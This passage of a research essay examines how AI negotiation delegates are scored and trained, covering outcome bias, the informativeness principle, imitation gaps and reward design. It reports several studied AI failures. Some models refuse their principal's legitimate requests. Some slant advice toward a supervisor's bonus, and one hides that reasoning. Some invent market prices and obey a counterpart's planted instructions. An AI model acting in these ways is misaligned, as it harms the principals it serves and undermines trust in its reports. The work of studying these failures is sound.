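Principals are unlikely to make such corrections by themselves. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life but kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything the physician knew, and the descriptions came in pairs that differed only in whether the treatment succeeded. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when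 he died. Over all the pairs, decisions scored 0.70 higher when the treatment succeeded. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the comparison with hindsight. In it, a man takes a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. Although he received $200 either way, people rated his choice 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned that it would have paid $300.

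Outcomes also affect whom people trust to decide for them. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student had chosen two gambles for both of them. After two wins, 18 became more willing to let that student decide again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. In some versions, the other student first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, yet participants still trusted the other student less after a loss followed by a switch.

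*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. After a failure, they rated physicians deciding for someone else lower than patients deciding for themselves (0.45 against 0.90), but they rated the two about the same after a success. Most participants believed that outcomes should count, so part of the effect may reflect their idea of a good decision rather than a mistake in applying it. But the 44 who said outcomes should not count also rated successes 0.75 higher than failures.

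### AI judges and AI memories

Language models, which evaluators increasingly use as judges, can also give too much weight to results. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that a judge ignores reasoning errors and considers only whether the final answer is correct.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what a judge can detect from the result alone. He inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the final reply. Four kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faulty runs, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as readily. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean runs, which reduced an apparent detection rate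 of 45% to about 5 percentage points for faults that did not affect the outcome.

An agent that keeps notes on its own work can let a lucky or unlucky result influence its later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested this in 256 simulated worlds with two tools, one more reliable than the other. A scripted run used one tool, the researchers assigned its outcome, and a model wrote a lesson for its next session. When the better tool had failed by chance, the report of the failure and the lesson together made the next session more likely to use the worse tool. When the report described a success instead, the same lesson led to the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. Adding three sentences about decision quality to the writing instructions reduced use of the worse tool after a chance failure to 7.5%. None of these experiments involved negotiation, but a delegate that writes "offer more next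 time" after a $50 offer fails would be making the same mistake.

### When the process is hidden

Baron and Hershey do not conclude that evaluators should ignore results. Their subjects knew everything the decision-maker had known, but a principal usually knows less than the delegate. In that case, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision, especially if the delegate may misreport what it did.

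Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which facts belong in such an assessment. A principal pays an agent whose conduct, a, it cannot observe. Both see a result, x, which depends on the agent's conduct and on luck. The principal may also see another signal, y. Holmstrom proved that basing pay on y as well as x can make both parties better off if and only if y adds information about the agent's conduct to what x already provides. The signal adds nothing when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

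f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) × h(y | x)

The second factor is the same whatever the agent did. Under this result, which economists call the informativeness principle, any free signal that passes the test is worth using, however noisy. The original proof relies on checking only whether small changes in conduct would benefit the agent. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, examine the principle without that shortcut.

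A signal about luck can pass the test. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a machine breaks down and the principal can find out which part failed. The repairman should earn more if that part was outside his control. But if an insured person's precautions affect only the chance of an accident, an insurer that already knows an accident happened learns nothing more about those precautions from the size of the damage.

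When the delegate's offer is hidden, the seller's minimum also passes the test. Suppose the principal knows only that the delegate made one offer and failed. If the minimum was $20, the delegate must have offered less than $20, so it cannot have followed the best policy. If the minimum was $90, the principal learns almost nothing from the failure, because any sensible offer would have failed. If the minimum was $55, the delegate did not offer $60, which is slightly in its favour. Holmstrom's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), his Nobel lecture, describes the general form of the $20 case, in which a result that good conduct could never have produced proves that the agent slacked.

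If the principal can read the delegate's offer, the seller's reply and minimum price reveal nothing more about the delegate's conduct. An offer of $50 is the same act whether the seller's minimum was $20 or $90. Results can still help the principal learn how common each kind of seller is, and so what such an offer earns on average, but only over many deals.

In his lecture, Holmstrom also warns against filtering out luck that the agent can respond to. Removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions. Similarly, if a delegate can choose which sellers to approach, an evaluator who corrects for each seller's minimum price gives the delegate no credit for finding a seller with a low minimum.

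## What does a delegate learn when it is scored against hindsight?

The score that developers use in training influences an AI delegate as pay influences a human agent, because training moves the model towards whatever behaviour raises the score. Training a new delegate on a benchmark can therefore give it the wrong policy, even if the benchmark is only slightly unfair to a finished delegate.

### The offer with the highest share

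Many tests score a deal by the share of the bargaining range that the delegate captured. If the bicycle delegate offers p dollars and a seller with a minimum of s accepts, its share is (100 − p)/(100 − s). A refusal counts as zero. Let x = (100 − p)/100 be the fraction of its limit that the delegate tries to keep. The average share over all sellers is

(1/100) ∫₀ᵖ (100 − p)/(100 − s) ds = x ln(1/x).

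This is highest when ln(1/x) = 1, so x is 1/e, or 36.8%, and the best offer is $63.21.

| Offer | Average gain | Average regret against the hindsight optimum | Average share, refusals counted as zero | Average share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $16.00 | $34.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| $50 | $25.00 | $25.00 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| $63.21 | $23.25 | $26.75 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| $80 | $16.00 | $34.00 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

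A delegate that learns to offer $63.21 instead of $50 raises its score from 0.35 to 0.37 but costs its principal an average of $1.75 per seller. The score is the share of the possible gain that the delegate captures, so a dollar counts for more when there is little to gain. With a seller whose minimum is $60, the higher offer gains $36.79 of a possible $40 and adds 0.92 to the score. With a seller who would give the bicycle away, the higher offer costs an extra $13.21 but lowers the score by only 0.13.

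Subtracting the hindsight optimum does not have this effect, because it lowers every policy's average by the same $50 (see section 1). Dividing by a number the delegate knows beforehand, such as its principal's limit, is also harmless, because that number is the same for every seller. An evaluator can use such a divisor to combine cheap and expensive items.

The ranking also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Dividing the average gain by the average hindsight optimum gives 50% for the $50 offer and 47% for the $63.21 offer, which ranks them correctly. TERMS-Bench uses both methods. Its share of the bargaining range averages the ratios, while its oracle measure divides one average by another. The competitive ratio uses the same shares but considers only the worst case.

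Leaving refusals out makes the score a worse measure, because the average share in completed deals is highest for offers close to zero, which hardly any seller accepts.

### Copying a teacher who knows the limit

Developers can also train a delegate to imitate a teacher. In a simulator, they can easily build a teacher that knows the counterpart's limit and always makes the best possible offer. But the delegate has to act without knowing that limit.

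Suppose the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $20 or $80, and the seller leaves after refusing an offer. The delegate can pay $5 to find out which.

| Policy | Gain if the minimum is $20 | Gain if the minimum is $80 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: knows the minimum and offers it | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| Pay $5 to find out, then offer the minimum | $75 | $15 | $45 |
| Always offer $20 | $80 | $0 | $40 |
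| Student: copies the teacher's offers | $50 | $10 | $30 |
| Always offer $80 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

The student sees the teacher offer $20 half the time and $80 half the time, but can't see why. It learns to choose between the two at random, so it often offers $80 to a seller who would take $20, or $20 to a seller who wants $80. It also never learns to pay for the information, because the teacher never needed to.

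Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between the teacher's policy and the one the student learns. They prove that, with the usual training objective, a perfect imitator chooses each action with the teacher's average probability over all the situations that look the same to the student. In their example, an agent faces several doors. One gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent can learn only by trial and error. Of the others, one gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The student never tries the code and learns to open one of the other doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3 if there are four doors in all.

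The loss from imitation can be far larger than the information gap. Suppose the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anything from $49 to $51. As in section 2, a perfect delegate offers $51 and gains $49, while the teacher, which is given the minimum, gains $50 on average. A student that copies the teacher's offers without that information offers a random amount in the same range. About half its offers are too low, so it gains only $24.83 on average. If training minimises the squared distance from the teacher's offer, the student always offers $50, half the sellers refuse, and it gains $25 on average. Either way, the student gains about $24 less than the perfect delegate, although the information gap is only $1.

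### Planning as if the limit were visible

A delegate can make a similar mistake without a teacher if it plans by imagining that it knows the limit. Bridge programs have long worked this way. They deal the hidden cards at random many times, solve each deal with all the cards face up, and play the card with the best average result. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed why a program using this method must play suboptimally, no matter how many deals it samples. They traced the failure to two problems, strategy fusion and non-locality.

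Strategy fusion occurs when a program plans as if it could act differently in situations it cannot tell apart. In the example with two sellers, suppose the delegate can also make small talk for a round, which costs nothing and reveals nothing. A planner that evaluates each seller separately, with the minimum visible, values small talk at $50 because it assumes the right offer will follow in the next round. It values paying for the information at only $45, because the minimum is already visible in each evaluation. It therefore makes small talk until the last round and then has to offer $20, for an average gain of $40.

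Non-locality means that the value of a position also depends on moves outside the part of the game that follows it. For instance, what a planner should infer from a seller's refusal depends on which other sellers would have accepted. A planner misses this if it looks only ahead and keeps the original odds after a refusal.

How much this matters depends on the game. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that sampling solved 66% of a large set of bridge problems, while a method designed to avoid these errors solved over 95%. Yet the bridge program GIB, which used sampling, did well against people. According to *Monte Carlo Methods*, it faced 34 of the world's best card players at the 1998 world championship, led at the halfway mark and finished 12th. The same source notes that such a program tends to put off important decisions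 and gathers information mostly by accident. That may do little harm in bridge, where every trick reveals cards anyway, but a negotiator who never asks a question may learn much less.

### When hidden information helps in training

A student can safely imitate its teacher where the teacher would do the same whatever the hidden facts were. For example, a teacher that knows the seller's minimum still refuses any price above its own principal's limit. Weihs and colleagues built a training method on this idea. A second part of the student's network, the imitator, learns only to imitate the teacher. The student also imitates the teacher where the imitator can reproduce the teacher's action, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d measures how far the imitator is from the teacher and α is a setting. In the example with two sellers, the imitator gives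 the teacher's offer a probability of one half, so d is ln 2 and the weight is 1/2^α. With α = 4, the weight is only 1/16, so the student can learn that asking earns more reward.

In the test with the doors, this method reached the optimum of 1, while the best methods that only imitated averaged −0.59. Imitating first and then switching to reward did not solve the problem, because a student that never enters a code has no success to learn from. Another test varied how far student and teacher could see in a grid. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when the teacher saw slightly further, although the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results.

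The developer can also train a better-informed teacher to earn a high reward while staying close to what the student would do, as in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026). In the bicycle example, such a teacher would lose credit for an offer that makes sense only to someone who knows the minimum.

Recent experiments with language models show that the kind of information given to the teacher matters. In on-policy self-distillation, a model (the student) attempts a problem, and a copy that has seen the solution (the teacher) supplies a probability for every possible next word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this work for mathematics and concludes that the teacher's extra information both creates the training signal and biases it. In *DOPD* (2026), students did worse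 when the teacher had final answers than when it had no extra information. They gained most when the teacher had an outline of the steps without the working. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that models that have seen the solution express less uncertainty, and that students that copy them reason worse. Telling the teacher to express more uncertainty did not prevent the decline.

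A good enough student could work out a mathematical solution from the question, but a delegate may not know enough to work out a seller's minimum. In that case, the delegate is never justified in sharing the teacher's confidence.

The safest way to use a hidden limit is in scoring. A simulator can subtract the hindsight optimum from every result without showing the delegate either the limit or the optimum. This leaves the best policy unchanged and, as with the bicycle in section 7, can remove much of the luck from the score.

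### Fifteen thousand negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues, whose model of bargaining appeared in section 1, used the same simulator to test language models and to train them. In April 2026 they reported a tournament between DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, 400 of which allowed a deal, so the tournament had 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price first, talks lasted at most ten rounds, and both sides could look up the product's past high and low prices.

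The score is the model's average share of the range in completed deals, multiplied by the proportion of possible deals it closed. This is in effect the average share with refusals counted as zero, the measure by which $63 is better than $50 for the bicycle.

| Model | Buyer: share | Buyer: deals | Buyer: score | Seller: share | Seller: deals | Seller: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
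| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |

The best model, o3, captured the largest share and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly enough to close. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it captured the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

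These scores don't measure how far the models were from the best policy. The simulator draws each seller's limit between 60% and 90% of the product's lowest past price. Suppose that price is $100, and a buyer with a limit of $120 knows this rule and can make one final offer. The buyer's best offer is $90. Every seller without a better prospect would accept it, but the buyer would capture only 69% of the range on average.

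Scoring by share of the range instead of dollars could also affect the ranking. As sellers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are 0.2 points apart. In the 20% of negotiations with the highest seller limits, Flash captured 61% of the range and GPT-4.1 captured 59%, with almost equal deal rates. A total in dollars would give expensive products more weight, which could put Flash ahead.

Some failures can be detected without a benchmark, such as a seller agreeing to a price below its own limit. When no price suited both sides and o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 did this in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

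### Two stages of training

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the supervised stage, the models imitated negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Each copy of DeepSeek-R1 was given only its own limit. The teacher was therefore more skilled than the student but had no information the student lacked, so hidden limits created no imitation gap.

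In the reinforcement stage, the models negotiated against GPT-4.1 and learned from a reward of up to 2.5 points. Up to 1.5 points were for well-formed actions and consistent offers. The remaining point was the share of the bargaining range the model captured, calculated with the limit-price optimum as the divisor. A model that made no deal earned none of that point.

The table shows results against GPT-4.1 where a deal was possible. Each cell gives the figure before training, after the supervised stage and after the reinforcement stage. The last column is the product of the other two.

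| Model and role | Share in completed deals | Deals closed | Average share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, buyer | 22% → 41% → 20% | 70% → 86% → 70% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, seller | 33% → 61% → 32% | 80% → 70% → 78% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| Qwen3-14B, buyer | 23% → 45% → 22% | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| Qwen3-14B, seller | 39% → 58% → 40% | 97% → 49% → 99% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

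Supervised training roughly doubled the share in most cases but made the models close fewer deals, except for the 8B buyer. Reinforcement learning returned both measures to about where they had started. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which the models had not negotiated against in training.

The paper blames the reward, which is zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal beyond one's own limit, so a model has no reason to refuse a bad deal. The results from negotiations where no deal was possible fit this explanation well. The 8B seller sold below its limit in 4% of them before training and in at most 0.5% after the supervised stage. After reinforcement learning, it did so in 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for such deals.

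It fits the fall in surplus less well. Where a deal is possible, zero is the right value for walking away, and a reward based on the average share should have favoured the supervised models in three of the four rows, but reinforcement learning lowered that average. Other parts of the reward may have outweighed the average share. For example, the consistency rules penalise a model for accepting an offer worse than one it refused earlier, or for making an offer worse than one the other side has already refused, and a model that accepts the first offer cannot break either rule.

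Measuring the reward in dollars might not have changed much either. The training method compares eight attempts at the same negotiation by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by their standard deviation. The limits are the same in all eight, so if the attempts differ only in surplus, the division cancels the width of the range, and dollars and shares have the same effect on training. To make dollar amounts matter in training, a developer would also have to remove that division.

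### SocialRL

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) had more success with reinforcement learning. Microsoft Research published their method, SocialRL, in August 2026. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for six kinds of negotiation. For the two price negotiations, the model first imitated examples. All rewards run from 0 to 1 and depend only on the final outcome, but they use different benchmarks.

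| Task | What the reward compares the outcome with | Before | After | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing objects) | Best fair and efficient split, given both sides' private values | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | The same | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Job Interview (five contract terms) | The deal that is best for the worse-off side | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
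| Craigslist (price) | Buyer's target price and the listing price | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Calendar (meeting time) | Best and worst times when both sides are free | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Marketplace (price) | Both sides' secret limits | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The trained models averaged 0.62, close to the much larger GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Hua and colleagues also combined the six skills in one model by training it on the tasks one after another. It averaged 0.63 when they ordered the tasks so that later ones would least harm performance on earlier ones, and 0.56 when they chose a deliberately bad order. A faster method, which trained one student to imitate the trained specialists, reached 0.60. Like DeepSeek-R1 in the Yale experiment, these teachers were more skilled than the student but had no extra information.

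The Marketplace reward is the share of the range between the two limits, so it has the same flaw as the bicycle calculation. A Craigslist buyer knows both prices in its reward, so the division is harmless in that task. In the first three tasks, the reward compares the outcome with the benchmark on an S-shaped curve. The curve preserves the order of outcomes within a scenario but changes how the model should treat risk. If the benchmark is 0.5, a certain outcome of 0.7 earns a reward of 0.77. An even chance of 0.5 or 1 has a higher average outcome, 0.75, but its average reward is lower, also 0.75.

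Despite that flaw, the gain in Marketplace is too large to be an effect of the scoring. The untrained buyer's first offer averaged 96% of its limit, and 62% of its opening messages revealed the limit or the budget. After training, first offers averaged 36% of the limit, and almost no opening messages revealed either figure. Both versions had the same information, so the untrained policy was far from the best one, although the trained model had also practiced.

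These results also bear on the Marketplace scores in section 4, where GPT-4.1 paid close to its limit and scored about zero. In SocialRL's version of the task, it scored 0.80. Hua and colleagues adapted the task and used three opponents in their final evaluations instead of the original one, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. But such a large difference for the same model shows that the score depends on more than the model.

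In the calendar task, the trained model scheduled meetings in 74% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a version without calendar training, but it got its principal's favourite time more often (38% against 16%). The reward is zero both for no meeting and for the worst of the times when both sides are free, so the model had no reason to accept that time even if its principal would much rather meet then than not at all.

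The Craigslist buyer learned to cite market prices. Such references rose from 4% of its messages to 30% after the supervised stage, although the simulator gave it no market prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model made some of them up. The reward depended only on the final price, so an invented comparison received the same reward as an honest argument that led to the same price.

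## When is a shortfall a failure of fidelity?

A delegate can earn less than the best policy would because it negotiates badly, or because it does not use the skill it has for its principal. The policy shortfall includes both kinds of loss. To separate them, let A be the highest average gain that this particular delegate could have earned for its principal, given its own abilities and information. The distance from hindsight then has three parts:

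E[H(s)] − V(π) = (E[H(s)] − V\*) + (V\* − A) + (A − V(π))

- The **information gap**, E[H(s)] − V\*, is what no delegate could have known how to gain.
- The **skill gap**, V\* − A, is what a better negotiator would have added with the same information.
- The **fidelity gap**, A − V(π), is what this delegate could have earned for its principal but did not.

Suppose the best offer a delegate can find for the bicycle is $60. It offers that when buying for itself, but offers $80 when buying for its principal. The principal gains $16 on average, $34 less than with hindsight. The information gap accounts for $25 of that shortfall, the skill gap for $1 and the fidelity gap for $8.

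Only the $8 is clearly a failure of fidelity. If the delegate had offered $80 because it could not work out a better offer, it would have done its best for its principal. The fidelity gap covers carelessness as well as disloyalty. A delegate that could have worked out the $60 offer but didn't bother has failed to use its full ability for its principal, even if it had no wish to help the seller.

### Taking on a job beyond one's ability

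One can object that an incompetent delegate also wrongs its principal, because it should not have taken the job. Trust law partly supports this. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law for US states on trustees' investments, requires reasonable care, skill and caution. According to the official comments, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), the standard is objective and compares professional trustees with prudent professionals and amateurs with prudent amateurs. A trustee who won the appointment by claiming special skill has a duty to use that skill. A professional who tries as hard as possible can therefore still breach the duty of prudence.

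The three-part division can account for much of the objection if the evaluator judges the delegate's conduct from the moment it accepts the job. Suppose a delegate can manage only $80 offers, while the principal would have offered $60 in person. By declining the job or admitting its limits, the delegate could have saved the principal $8 on average. If it knew this and kept quiet, the $8 counts toward the fidelity gap, even though every later offer was the best it could make. If it had no reason to doubt itself, the $8 remains part of the skill gap. The loss may still reflect a breach of care, but it isn't disloyalty, and the principal should respond differently. More training or simpler tasks can help an unskilled delegate, but if the delegate is disloyal, the principal also has to doubt its reports.

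A language model seldom chooses its jobs. The company that sells it as an expert negotiator is the one claiming that it is skilled, so a principal can reasonably hold the company to the professional standard even if the model negotiated as well as it could.

### Would the delegate do better for itself?

An evaluator can't observe A directly, but can look for conditions in which the same model does better even though it receives no extra facts or advice. The table illustrates this with three imaginary delegates' offers for the bicycle.

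| Delegate | Buying for itself | Buying for a principal | Buying for a principal while the seller pays the delegate's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Half-hearted | $60 | $80 | $80 |
| Conflicted | $60 | $60 | $80 |

The half-hearted delegate earns $8 less for its principal than for itself. The conflicted delegate loses the same $8 only when someone else profits from a high price. The unskilled delegate offers $80 in every case, so comparing the cases gives no evidence that it is holding back.

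In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested models that were not acting on anyone's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played both a shopper and a vendor haggling over household goods. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit. This knowledge should have helped that side, but in all five models it got the smaller share, between 28% and 42% of the surplus. Uninformed players made opening offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two-thirds of trials, whereas informed players made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

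A delegate that wastes its knowledge of the counterpart's limit is therefore not necessarily disloyal, since these models also wasted it when playing for themselves. But this does not prove that they were unable to use it. As a seller, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 47% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit and 29% when it alone knew both, so it could bargain harder than it did with full information. Perhaps it failed to see how to use the information, or perhaps it preferred moderate demands once it knew what the other side could afford. A delegate with that preference might be just as generous with its own money, in which case comparing how it bargains for a principal with how it bargains for itself would miss the fidelity gap.

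The evaluator also has to keep the role the same. In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models captured more surplus as sellers than as buyers, so a model that does better for a selling principal than for a buying one does not necessarily favour the seller. Swapping two models between the roles helps to identify skill. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also earned more as a buyer, $824 against $562. An advantage of about $250 in both roles points to greater skill, because a bias towards sellers would have helped GPT-5.2 as a seller and hurt it as a buyer.

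Instructions can also reveal unused ability. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a user prompt of about thirty tokens (word fragments) stopped twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The models could evidently make better recommendations, although a prompt that suggests a method supplies some skill as well as motivation. In the bicycle example, telling the delegate to "bargain as you would for yourself" would test its willingness, but telling it to "offer half the limit" would give it the answer. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B a checklist of an agent's duties, the model's rate of faithful success did not change significantly, which suggests that it had not merely overlooked those duties.

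Improvement from training shows less about what a delegate could have done than about what its developer could have achieved. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), training Qwen3-4B against adversarial counterparts reduced leaks of private information by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. The model had no access to those skills before training, so its earlier leaks may have come from a lack of skill.

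### Who gains from the shortfall?

A more direct test for disloyalty is to change who benefits from bad advice while keeping the task the same. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) did this by asking eight models, in April 2026, whether a fictional company should cut spending that would pay off later. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was either slightly above that target or $30,000 short, in which case a cut could secure the bonus. The instructions asked for objective advice and told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

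When the forecast fell short, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget. The increase was 4.3 points for those that reported to the auditor and 3.5 for those that reported to the board. Some of the increase may be a sensible response to weak income, so the sign of disloyalty is how much larger it was under the chief executive. The difference was 4.2 points compared with the other two groups combined, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.027), and 3.8 points compared with the auditor group alone, which is less certain (p = 0.065). The forecast made no detectable difference to recommendations on equipment purchases, which could not affect the bonus.

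A follow-up changed only who would receive the bonus. The models recommended 12.2 points more in cuts when the bonus was their supervisor's and 4.2 points more when it was another executive's. The facts about the investment were the same, so a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. In the main experiment, Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at risk, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

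An evaluator could test a negotiation delegate in the same way by telling it first that its operator receives a commission from one seller, and then that another company receives it. The situation is realistic. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) warns that the company deploying an agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

Sponsored listings provide weaker evidence because they also change the task. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time in an ordinary simulated shop. When the shop put sponsored products near the top of the results, the rate fell to 63.3%. The model could still sort and filter the list, but the layout made a good choice harder to find, so the model may have been careless or misled rather than loyal to the shop.

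A delegate can also be disloyal without causing a shortfall. Suppose it offers $50, the best offer, but secretly takes $10 from the seller. Under agency law, as Riedl and Desai describe it, all benefits of the agent's work belong to the principal, so the delegate owes the principal that $10. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it causes harm. The conflict will also remain at the next decision, when the best offer for the principal may no longer suit the delegate.

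### PrincipalBench and mistaken identity

PrincipalBench tests whether a delegate protects its principal while remaining useful to it. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave 13 models private instructions from a principal and a conversation with someone whose interests might conflict with the principal's. In one case, the delegate must not reveal that a car's seller would accept $12,000. The test counts leaks, giving in under pressure, and refusing the principal's own reasonable requests as failures, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

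Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed in at most 19.5% of cases. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The last three failed mainly because they refused too much, missing a legitimate request in 67% of cases and leaking in only 3%.

A refusal harms the principal as much as a lack of skill would, and neither proves divided loyalty. Li and Shi acknowledge that they did not test the same models in ordinary conversations with one user, so they can't tell whether the models are overcautious with everyone or only when a third party is involved.

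The cause is clearer in one of their smaller tests. When a prompt told the delegate to treat its counterpart as an adversarial stranger, the delegate refused its principal's requests in 9 of 12 cases. When a label on each message identified the speaker, refusals fell to 3 of 12. In most of those nine cases, the delegate was able and willing to do the work for its principal but had apparently mistaken the principal for the counterpart.

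Similar confusion can make a delegate obey the counterpart. Four of the seven tactics in Liu's test changed the counterpart's words but not its concessions. Averaged over the 17 models, faithful success was 38% with a cooperative counterpart and 25% when the counterpart's messages contained planted instructions, such as a demand for a passport number. False deadlines and invented policies made almost no difference. The models' bargaining ability had not changed, but some models lacked the separate skill of recognising who is entitled to give orders.

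### Beliefs and reasons

The delegate's stated beliefs can rule out some explanations for a shortfall. If it reports that a seller will probably accept $50 and then offers $80, it didn't make the high offer out of ignorance of the market. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Qwen and DeepSeek agents estimated the other side's priorities well but did not use those estimates to get better terms. When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer gained about 0.07 in utility with either model, and the DeepSeek seller lost slightly. If a delegate's beliefs are correct, the shortfall may still come from a lack of skill or a lack of willingness, and the beliefs alone don't show which.

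Stated reasons can reveal more, particularly when the evaluator can compare a model's working notes with what it told the principal. In one trial, So and Imas found that the model had worked out in its notes how a cut would earn the chief executive the bonus, then added that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It recommended cutting the project because of staffing risk and weak margins, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that the two texts alone do not establish why they differ, though the omission looks like concealment. Across all trials, explicit calculations of the bonus became more common when the target was at risk, by 14.5 percentage points under the chief executive and 4.2 under the auditor. Together with the change in recommendations, this increase is better evidence than a single set of notes.

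A delegate can also give good reasons for a bad offer, so an evaluator should use those reasons to form a suspicion, then test that suspicion by changing the incentives.

### Trustees and brokers

The main argument for the ex-ante standard is fairness. Nobody can follow an instruction to offer exactly what a stranger would secretly accept, so a delegate should not be blamed for failing to do it.

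Section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act adopts this standard. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Reviewing compliance*, compliance depends on "the facts and circumstances existing at the time" of the trustee's decision, not on hindsight. The official comment adds that "trustees are not insurers". The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* goes further. It tests the trustee's conduct rather than the return, and failing to match a financial index is not evidence of a breach.

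The rule does not excuse ignorance that the trustee could have avoided, because trustees must make a reasonable effort to verify relevant facts. The comments cite a California case in which trustees lent money against land without having it appraised, and the court held them liable for the losses. The Act also judges each investment as part of the whole portfolio. By analogy, a delegate's offer would be judged as part of its policy, because the principal cares about the policy's average result.

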